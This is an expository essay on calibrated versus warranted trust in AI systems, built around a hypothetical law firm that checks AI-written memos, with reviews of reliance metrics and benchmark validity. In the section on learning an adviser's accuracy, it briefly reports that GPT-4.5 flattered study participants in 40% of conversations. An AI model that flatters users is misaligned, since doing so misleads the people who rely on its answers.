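# Warranted trust and outcome-calibrated trust in AI systems

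## Trust, reliance and answers that nobody can check

Trust in an AI system is the attitude of someone who expects the system to do what they rely on it for and accepts the risk that it will not. Engineers and psychologists have studied trust in computer advice since the 1980s, when decision aids came into use in several fields and people worried about the safety of nuclear power plants. The attitude matters because people act on a machine's errors when they trust it too much and discard its good work when they trust it too little. Researchers have mostly judged trust by comparing it with how often the machine is right, which requires somebody to know the right answers. AI systems now produce a good deal of work for which nobody knows the right answers, or for which finding them would take as much effort as redoing the work.

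### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The agent can be a human or a machine. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. A pilot relies on an autopilot by leaving it in control, and a lawyer relies on an AI-drafted brief by filing it.

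Trust usually leads to reliance, but not always. Lee and See borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on AI they don't trust. In the interviews behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because it was the only help available at two in the morning. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on people who took advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn that a measure of trust does not show whether people rely on the AI at the right moments.

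Trustworthiness is a system's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do, whatever they think of it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates how trust can be misplaced with the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Alemi's patients very likely trusted a doctor who was not trustworthy. People can also distrust someone who is trustworthy, as when prejudice leads them to disbelieve a competent witness.

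Trustworthiness is always specific to some task or behaviour. Durán and Pozzi point out that a patient may trust a physician with prescriptions but not with car repairs. AI researchers use the term "contract" for the specific behaviour that a person trusts a system to show. A system can keep a contract to give correct answers while breaking a contract to treat groups of people equally.

On a view that Durán and Pozzi survey, and that many philosophers hold, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment from the one trusted. A friend who reveals a secret can betray a person in a way that a car that fails to start cannot. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on AI systems but cannot, strictly speaking, trust them. The engineers' less demanding sense of trust is enough here, because a person who "merely" relies on a machine can still have good or bad grounds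 for expecting it to work.

### Over-trust and under-trust

Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and under-trust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See give cases of both. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

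Both words describe a person's general attitude to a system. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single decisions. A person over-relies by accepting an output that is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting one that is right. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a user who knows this accepts everything it produces. The user's trust is at the right level, but the user still over-relies five times in every hundred. To avoid those errors, the user would have to tell the wrong outputs from the right ones, which takes more than knowing how often the system is right overall.

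Over-reliance gets most of the attention, especially in law. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions about material that AI fabricated, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. No comparable record exists of sound AI drafts that lawyers rejected, because those rejections don't come before a court. Yet *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes under-reliance as potentially just as harmful, and cites users who hesitated to accept predictions from models substantially more accurate than people.

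### Where the idea of calibrated trust came from

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of appropriate trust to early studies of computer-based decision aids, whose users often followed the advice even when it was plainly wrong. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's trust in such aids to what the aids could do. Lee and See drew this work together in 2004 and described what makes a good match between trust and capability. Their paper became a standard reference for research on AI.

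The people in those older studies could usually see whether the machine had been right. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. When the controller performed badly, their trust in it dropped quickly. People can judge some automation, such as a pump controller, only by using it. Lee and See therefore held that in most cases people must rely on automation before their trust in it can grow. Even the crew of the *Royal Majesty* eventually learned that their system had been wrong, when the ship ran aground.

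When a machine's observed results soon reveal its capability, it makes little difference whether one compares trust with the capability or with the results. But errors in a written analysis can stay hidden. A client can follow bad legal advice for years without anything going visibly wrong, so a lawyer who based that advice on a machine's analysis learns nothing from having relied on it.

### Ten thousand memos

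A hypothetical law firm has an AI system that writes 10,000 legal research memos a year. Each memo answers a question, such as whether a client can enforce a certain clause in a certain state, and a partner uses the answer to advise the client. The contract, in the sense above, is that the memo states the governing law correctly and leaves out nothing important. The firm's senior lawyers have time to check 200 memos by researching each question from the beginning and then comparing the two answers. The other 9,800 go to partners without this check.

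Software can still look up every citation in those 9,800 memos. The non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, offers developers a tool that matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million. But the lookup establishes only that a case exists, so it removes the crudest errors and leaves the ones that are hardest to see. Hicks explains that someone has to read a real case with care to find that it does not support the point, and needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, to find that a later court set it aside. Noticing a needless concession or a dropped argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute. According to research that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes make mistakes of this last kind, in prose that looks like ordinary legal writing.

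### How an answer becomes uncheckable

The most obvious obstacle to checking AI output is the time it takes. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the time AI saves lawyers is offset by their duty to verify its output by hand, so the net gain is often negligible. Yuvaraj offers this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and it surely holds better for some tasks than for others. Looking up a citation takes moments, but confirming a legal conclusion may take as long as reaching it did. Penalties can still keep people checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) attributes the survival of checking in legal practice to sanctions that make skipping a check worse for lawyers than doing it. However, courts see the briefs that lawyers file but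 not the memos that circulate inside a firm.

Sometimes the user lacks the expertise to check an answer. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, notes that people who represent themselves use AI but are the least able to verify its output. Where a judge has adopted the state's model rule, these litigants must still review AI-assisted filings as a lawyer would. A partner reading a memo on an unfamiliar branch of tax law has a milder version of the same problem.

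Sometimes the result that would show whether an answer was right comes too late or never comes. If a memo predicts that a court would enforce a clause, a ruling would test the prediction, but it may come years later or, if the parties settle, never. Durán and Pozzi mention NarxCare, software widely used in the United States to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. If a physician withholds opioids because of a high score, nobody will find out whether the patient would have misused them.

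Omissions are harder to detect than errors in the text. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the system missed. A reader can check errors of commission against the record, but nothing in the text points to an omission, and finding one means redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. Williams cites a New York judge who named the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

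Finally, there may be no single right answer. Legal researchers seldom have uncontested ground truth, meaning a correct answer to score an output against. Williams observes that what counts as correct depends on the jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's goals. Two competent senior lawyers can redo the same memo and disagree with both the original and each other.

### When the researcher cannot check either

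It matters a great deal whether only the user is unable to check an AI's answer or the researcher is unable to check it too. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers had to know whether the AI's advice was correct on every question in order to count over-reliance and under-reliance. The participants, who were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, did not know. Experiments of this design show how people behave when they don't know the correct answer but the researcher does. If the researcher didn't know either, the experiment could record that a participant accepted the advice, but not whether accepting it was a mistake.

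"Researcher" here means anyone who evaluates the system, including an outside auditor or the firm's own senior lawyers. The two positions compare as follows for the memos.

| Obstacle | Partner who reads the memo | Evaluator with experts and time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs as much as the work | Cannot check within the budget | Can check a sample |
| Missing expertise | Cannot check | Can check |
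| The result comes years later | Cannot check yet | Cannot check yet |
| Omission | Cannot check from the memo alone | Can redo the research, which may miss the same authority |
| No single right answer | Cannot settle it | Can record how experts divide, but cannot settle it |

If the firm's senior lawyers draw their 200 memos at random from the batch of 10,000 and can score them, they can estimate how many of the rest are faulty, though not which ones. They cannot make that estimate where even experts have no way to score a memo. Williams holds that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents at all, because each is a particular piece of writing and a verdict on one does not carry over to the next. That seems too strong for a case like the firm's, where the memos are a finite batch that can be sampled at random.

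### Two definitions of appropriate trust

Researchers do not agree on what makes trust appropriate. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 65 papers and found many overlapping terms, the most common of which was "calibrated trust". Two ideas in that literature conflict.

*Outcome-calibrated trust*: trust in a system is appropriate when its level matches the system's observed accuracy.

*Warranted trust*: trust in a system is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would change if the trustworthiness changed.

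Under the first definition, the firm bases its trust on the memos' track record, meaning the scored results of past outputs. If 188 of the 200 redone memos prove correct, a partner should be about 94% confident in the next one of the same kind. American lawyers already work under a loose version of this idea. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 advised that a lawyer may need to verify less where "prior experience" with a tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. An article in the National Law Review calls that guidance wrong. One problem, at least for the memos, is that almost all of a partner's experience is with memos that nobody redid, so the partner knows only that they looked right.

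The second definition, which Mehrotra and colleagues take from work by Alon Jacovi and others, bases the firm's trust on whatever makes the system good at legal research. The partner might trust it because of how its developers trained it, because an auditor examined it, or because engineers understand the mechanism that produces its answers. Each of these is an indicator, meaning evidence of trustworthiness other than the correctness of the memo. People often trust one another on such grounds. Lee and See remark that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, not because they have tested a particular engineer's ability.

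Those schools and regulators, though, had examinations to mark and failed bridges to learn from. Somebody also has to establish that a given training method yields sound legal research, or that a given auditor can tell a good system from a bad one, and the natural way is to test them on cases whose answers are already known. Does warranted trust free the firm from checking outputs, or does it only move the checking to another place, an earlier time or a different person? If it only moves the checking, what basis for trust remains when whoever does the checking can't recognise a right answer either?

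## Trust matched to observed accuracy

Outcome-calibrated trust is easy to define and, once someone has scored the answers, to apply. But a partner whose trust matches the memos' 94% accuracy may still accept wrong memos and reject correct ones, so researchers have developed finer measures of how well trust and reliance fit a system.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used three terms to describe how well trust matches capability. *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. *Resolution* is how sharply trust separates different levels of capability. If a person trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, their trust has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or follows changes in its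 capability over time (temporal specificity).

Trust based on the firm's 94% figure could lack specificity, because accuracy may differ by subject. Suppose that 160 of the 200 checked memos dealt with contracts and 2 of them were wrong, while 10 of the 40 on tax were wrong. The system would be right on almost 99% of contract questions and 75% of tax questions. A partner who trusts every memo at 94% is well calibrated on average, but trusts the contract memos slightly too little and the tax memos far too much. Sorting the memos into narrower groups would improve the fit, but each group would contain fewer checked memos, and lawyers could disagree about which range of questions to use when measuring reliability.

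Lee and See compared trust with a system's capability, which nobody observes directly, so in practice people have to use observed accuracy instead. Even an accurate measure of a system's accuracy may not change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

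### Telling right advice from wrong

In many recent experiments, researchers measure reliance case by case instead of measuring general trust. Raees and Papangelis trace this approach to Schemmer and colleagues, who in 2023 defined appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on that distinction. To measure it, researchers ask a participant to answer a question alone, then show the AI's answer, then ask for a final answer.

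Not every question is informative. If the participant and the AI were both right from the start, the participant's acceptance of the advice reveals nothing about judgement. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the questions on which exactly one of the two was right, and compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = questions on which the user switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ all questions on which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.
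- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = questions on which the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all questions on which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Perfect judgement gives 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used RAIR, 9 used RSR, and 16 reported the plain accuracy of final decisions, which cannot separate good judgement from luck or a good adviser.

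Researchers need both ratios because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

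*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice that combines several kinds of data, found something similar. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations had no detectable effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. A greater willingness to follow advice would explain the gain, because following advice more often raises appropriate reliance when most of the advice is right.

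### Three users of one system

How much people rely on an AI system is different from how well they judge its answers. For example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three people use it, and each would alone get half the questions right, both among those the AI got right and among those it got wrong. When they reject an AI answer, they set it aside and answer the question themselves, sometimes reaching the same answer.

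User A accepts every answer and scores 80. User B accepts 80 answers at random. Of these, 64 are right, and B gets 10 of the other 20 questions right alone, for a score of 74. User C also accepts 80 answers but chooses better, so 72 of them are right. C gets 10 of the other 20 questions right alone and scores 82.

| User | Accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | RAIR | RSR | Score |
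|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 20% | 74 |
| C | 80 | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 90% | 60% | 82 |

B and C both accept answers at a rate that matches the AI's average accuracy, but only C accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If someone accepts answers at random, at any rate, their RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. The two ratios add up to 100% for A and B, and to 150% for C.

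B also does worse than A, who doesn't try to match trust to accuracy. Trusting an AI at 80% means expecting it to be right 80% of the time, which doesn't imply that one should accept 80% of its answers. B can't tell which answers are wrong and can only replace a rejected answer with a guess, so each rejection lowers B's expected score. How much to rely on a system depends on what the user can do without it and whether the user can spot its errors, neither of which can be determined from the system's accuracy.

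In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors seemed more willing to accept an AI's advice, right or wrong, when they trusted it more. Each doctor diagnosed 30 cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, and learned the correct diagnosis after each case. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. Raising or lowering trust therefore reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Srinivasan and Thomason cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by showing people reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. They tested this on the doctors' task and on science questions for laypeople.

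### What misplaced reliance costs

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, identify a contradiction in the usual count of over-reliance and under-reliance. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which researchers class as over-reliance. User B fits this pattern, scoring above the 50 that B would score alone but below the AI's 80. Although 16 of B's 26 errors come from accepting wrong answers, B would do better by accepting more of the AI's answers.

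Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how much a person relies on the AI from how well the person chooses when to do so. They define the reliance level, γ, only for questions on which the user and the AI disagree, because where they agree there is nothing to choose between:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ user's own answer)

They then compare the user's actual score, S, with three others. The baseline, R₀, is the expected score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. The ideal score, R, belongs to a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and makes the best possible choice each time. The constrained ideal, R(γ), belongs to the same rational decision-maker when forced to rely on the AI exactly as often as the real user does. From these come two kinds of loss:

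reliance loss = (R − R(γ)) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R(γ) − S) ÷ (R − R₀)

In the example, the users and the AI disagree on 50 questions, and the AI is right on 40 of them. Suppose the questions contain enough clues for an ideal reader to pick the right answer every time the two differ. That reader would side with the AI in 80% of the disagreements, which is the appropriate reliance level, and would score 90, against a baseline of 80. A always relies on the AI, and so has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. B and C rely on it at the appropriate level, so they have no reliance loss. But B's discrimination loss is (90 − 74) ÷ 10 = 1.6, which is more than the whole possible gain from combining human and AI, and C's is 0.8.

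If the questions contain no clues, the best anyone can do is follow the AI every time, so A's reliance is now perfect and B under-relies. The AI's accuracy is the same with or without clues, so an observer who knows only the accuracy cannot tell whether A relies on the AI too much.

Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. People who misjudge how often the AI is right may benefit from information about its accuracy, while people who know how often it is right but still choose badly may need better incentives, clearer displays or a prompt to think before they decide. Measuring loss in points also gives trivial mistakes little weight. A user who follows the AI when it is only slightly more likely than they are to be wrong loses almost nothing, but a simple count treats this like any other case of over-reliance.

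### Scored cases, a fair sample and a stable system

All these measures require someone to know the right answers on the tested cases. Extending the results to untested cases requires more. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish a system's empirical error, its average error on the n test cases, from its expected error, its average over the whole population from which the cases came:

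empirical error = (1/n) × Σ loss(system's answer, right answer)

expected error = E[loss(system's answer, right answer)]

The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test cases meet three conditions. They must be independent of the system, so developers must not have trained it on them. They must also be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

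Scoring is hard even when the questions are easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test from questions that people find simple and AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 315 groups of closely related questions and dropped 64 because too few people could solve a sample question. They audited the remaining 251 and removed another 115 because the questions were ambiguous, the reference answers were wrong, the answers were hard to grade automatically, or the variants changed the task. Nearly half of the audited groups failed even though the questions were simple, so an answer key for legal memos needs at least as much care.

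The number of scored cases limits how low an error rate anyone can establish. If a system errs at rate p, and its errors are independent, the chance that n checked memos contain no faulty one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The firm's lawyers found 12 faulty memos in their sample of 200, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. At those rates, the 9,800 unchecked memos would include about 340 to 1,000 faulty ones. Even if all 200 had been correct, the lawyers could only have put the error rate below about 1.5%, which still allows some 150 faulty memos in a year's 10,000. To show that the system errs no more than once in 10,000 memos, they would have to redo about 30,000 of them, three years' output, and find no errors.

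These bounds hold only if the sample is fair, which the firm can ensure by drawing memos at random from its own batch. Most published figures for AI systems come from benchmarks (standard sets of scored questions) and from data that people happened to put online. *Epistemic limits of passive data collection in complex social systems* (Nickel, 2024) examines what such data can establish. Developers usually train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. This works well when they control the collection and sample evenly from everything they care about, but badly when they passively collect whatever a social system has produced, because people write a great deal about a few popular subjects and very little about most others.

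Nickel calls a test valid if its estimate θ is close to the true error L in nearly all the "possible worlds" that fit the data and the tester's assumptions:

Pr(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated gap and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Nickel proves that for passively collected data this condition fails over the vast majority of the domain, unless the tester adds strong assumptions about the world. Question answering is among the tasks affected. Gathering more data of the same kind is a prohibitively inefficient remedy, and so is adding small benchmarks.

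The proof gives every possible fact in the domain the same weight, but a law firm cares about the legal questions its clients ask, and its 200 memos come from those questions. Nickel's result therefore doesn't affect the firm's estimate. It does undermine inferring from a model's good score on widely published legal questions that the model is competent across the law, including on the obscure points where a partner most wants help.

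Even with a fair sample, an accuracy score may measure the wrong thing. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the term "construct validity" from psychological testing, where a test has it if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. One of their examples is WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. A government is justified in using its scores to choose a forecasting model only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions that depend on the forecasts. Similarly, if the firm's lawyers count a wrong date and a missed controlling decision as one error each, they may prefer the more dangerous of two systems.

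The system must also stay the same after its accuracy is measured. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. By the time they evaluated models, it had been withdrawn and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left it out of the evaluation. A firm that had scored 200 answers from the older model would have had to start again. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers know little about how well the gains measured in human-AI teamwork hold up when the AI is updated or its users change as they learn.

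### What a high average can conceal

A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions can depend on how accuracy is defined. Kelly and colleagues arranged their final 544 questions in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. They measured how often a model answered correctly on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. By the stricter standard they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

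The difference is large, but it would be larger if errors were independent. If every answer had an independent 3% risk of error, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The models did much better because their errors cluster. They answer most families correctly every time and fail repeatedly on a few. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. A user who expects 97% accuracy on everything therefore trusts such a model slightly too little on most text questions and too much on some questions about pictures. This is an example, in a current system, of the failure of specificity that Lee and See described.

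Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so their figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They do show that "observed accuracy" is incomplete unless we specify which accuracy we mean. A partner who asks one question once needs the single-try figure, while a firm that builds a procedure assuming the system will handle every version of a routine question needs the stricter one.

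### Learning whether an adviser is right

The argument so far assumes that users know the system's track record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn it from experience. In the third of their four experiments, 420 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions. Some had conversations of up to five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and others saw only a one-line hint.

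The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each question, and the others never did. On the fifth question, every assistant argued for a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen a question that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so anyone who followed the advice switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

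Among participants who conversed with the assistant, these shares followed its advice on the last question:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied more on an assistant that had been accurate. Without it, they followed the unhelpful assistant at least as readily as the helpful one (48% versus 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The first two experiments showed the same pattern on questions participants were unsure about. With feedback, 95% followed a helpful assistant and 61% followed an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

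The participants without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad on questions they felt sure about. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But they learned nothing from this about the assistant itself, so in terms of the earlier example, they had some of C's discrimination but no calibration.

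People can still be misled when they match their trust to an assistant's observed accuracy. The 67% of participants in the table who gave up a correct answer had good evidence that the assistant was reliable, and they had adjusted their trust to that evidence. Trust based on a track record depends on the assumption that the adviser will keep behaving as it has. Jones and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 and they had to run their fourth experiment with GPT-5. The new model flattered participants in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for the old one.

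The experiments were short and artificial. The students had no money at stake, and few real assistants are wrong every time. In earlier studies with human advisers, people had calibrated their trust somewhat without feedback, partly by noticing when a confident adviser agreed with them. Jones and colleagues removed that clue by making the assistant agree with each participant exactly half the time in the first four conversations. Someone who used an assistant for months would have more evidence than these students had. Still, the results count against the hope that people will work out a system's accuracy just by using it, because reliance on the model was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors.

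### The objection that calibration needs an oracle

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers apply calibration far beyond the problems it suits. Calling trust calibrated, they say, assumes an oracle that can judge whether the AI's outputs are correct. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path offers no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about the path's length, but knowing this helps little in judging the decision to follow its recommendation.

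Benk and Sokol draw on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the possible states, options and consequences are all known, even if their probabilities are not. In a large world, some of them are unknown or unknowable, and people may still be working out what they want. Besides the oracle, calibration requires fixed goals, options and standards for judging advice. In a large world, advice may change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol argue that many experiments avoid this difficulty by turning a large-world problem into a small-world one with a known answer.

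Benk and Sokol discuss a reply from decision theorists, who say that calibration needs a better formal basis and that the framework of Guo and colleagues supplies one. In 2025, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline went further, arguing that an experiment that doesn't specify the decision problem in terms of utilities can describe what people do but cannot rigorously establish that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that a framework with known utilities, an ideal reasoner and a best attainable score works only once somebody has defined the problem, and that insisting on it excludes the most interesting cases.

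The decision theorists are right that nobody can call reliance mistaken without a standard for what would have been better. But their formulas don't provide that standard, because every quantity in Guo and colleagues' framework, from the baseline to the discrimination loss, requires the right answer as an input.

How much of the objection remains depends on the contract. The firm's lawyers can score whether a memo cites the controlling decision, which is a small-world question, but whether the client should sue is closer to the hiker's choice of path. The objection is also too strong as a general claim, because calibration doesn't require the right answer for every output, and the firm needs right answers only for its sample of 200. Where experts cannot score even a sample, Benk and Sokol's point holds in full, because there is no observed accuracy for the level of trust to match.

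Even where scoring is possible, it happens after the decision. Ferrario and colleagues note that if the truth were available when the decision was made, the AI's prediction would be redundant. A partner who already knew the answer to the client's question would not need the memo. Outcome-calibrated trust therefore always relies on an inference from scored cases to an unscored one, and the inference holds only if the new case resembles the old ones. Nickel observes that using a test to validate its own assumptions is circular. Redoing another 200 memos would make the firm's estimate of last year's error rate more precise, but to expect the same rate next year, the firm also needs some reason to think that the system and the questions it receives will stay the same.

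## Trust caused by trustworthiness

A firm has more reason to expect next year's memos to be as good as last year's if it knows what makes the system good. Warranted trust builds on this idea. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness, so a person's trust can match how trustworthy the system is and still be unwarranted.

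### Risk, contract and capacity

In this account, trust requires risk. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score takes a risk, because a wrong score may lead to a loan that the borrower never repays. The officer trusts the score only if they see that outcome as both undesirable and possible. Someone who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing from a mistake, isn't trusting the system. This requirement excludes a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for research on explaining language models, by how much effort each task demands of a person and how serious a mistake would be. Only two or three of the tasks involved enough of both for a question about trust to be very meaningful.

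Trust also requires a contract, and Jacovi and colleagues urge researchers to say which one they mean. Even "the model is correct" needs clarifying. On their view, trusting a model's correctness means trusting that one can tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a credit-scoring model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. The loan officer can now use the scores for the first group, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

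A person's trust that an AI system will keep a contract is warranted if the system's capacity to keep it causes that trust. The capacity causes the trust if it is "theoretically possible to manipulate" the capacity in a way that changes the person's trust.

Distrust works the same way, and is warranted if the system's incapacity causes it. In symbols, let w be the system's actual capacity, and let T(w) be the trust that the person would have if someone set the capacity to w and left alone everything that doesn't depend on it. Trust is warranted if

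T(w′) ≠ T(w) for some w′ ≠ w

Sociologists usually judge trust between people by its result, and call it justified if the trusted person didn't betray it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that luck complicates this standard, since a capable and well-meaning person may fail because of a cold. They think a causal definition suits AI better because a machine has no real intentions and its capabilities are well defined. The claim about capabilities is doubtful for a system like the law firm's, whose ability to write a correct memo varies from question to question.

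### Trust won by a polished interface

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a user who trusts a model to make correct predictions because its interface looks good. The user may often be right, because a developer with a large budget can pay for both a good interface and a good model. But the trust is unwarranted because the model's performance does not cause it. If engineers damaged the model and left the interface unchanged, the user would trust the model just as much.

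People judge trustworthiness by appearances. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) cites a survey in which 2,500 people judged whether they could trust various websites. Participants mentioned the "design look" more often than any other cue.

Jacovi and colleagues accept that, under this definition, a person can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, even though the system will not let them down. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to care about such trust anyway. A patient who trusts a sound system only because it is convenient gets good advice this time but is likely to trust a dangerous system just as readily.

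Many writers lose this distinction by treating "warranted" and "calibrated" as synonyms. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe warranted trust as trust that is calibrated with trustworthiness, and Jacovi and colleagues mention that usage without objecting to it. Miller, who helped to write the original definition, uses both senses in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022). Miller repeats that trustworthiness must cause warranted trust, but then gives a table that classes all trust in a trustworthy system as warranted. The table therefore counts the interface user's trust as warranted whenever the model is good, while the causal definition never does. "Warranted" should keep its causal sense, since "calibrated" already covers the other.

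### Reasoning and behaviour as causes of trust

Jacovi and colleagues divide the causes of warranted trust into two kinds. *Intrinsic trust* comes from how the system reasons. It requires that the user correctly understand how the system reached its answer, and that this reasoning match what the user expects of good reasoning for the task. A small decision tree is easy to follow because it reaches its answer through a short series of simple questions, but a layperson who has no idea how an expert would approach the problem gains no intrinsic trust from following it.

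The expectations behind intrinsic trust can be modest. A patient may trust a doctor for citing respectable studies without being able to understand them. Someone using a program to classify texts may expect only that it ignores the number of commas. An expectation counts as long as it is useful for keeping the contract, so a mistaken one can do harm. For example, a law partner who believes that a newer decision always outranks an older one would approve of a system that followed that rule, even when the newer decision came from a lower court. Intrinsic trust also depends on whether an explanation reveals the system's real reasoning, which researchers have to test separately.

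*Extrinsic trust* comes from how the system behaves under evaluation. The human equivalent is trusting a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. For AI systems, the evidence can be the opinion of an expert who has examined the system, its results in actual use, or its score on a test set with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust "trust in the evaluation scheme". It therefore requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy system. An evaluation is trustworthy if only a system able to keep the contract can pass it. This requires the same conditions as a sound estimate of accuracy, such as a fair sample and a stable system.

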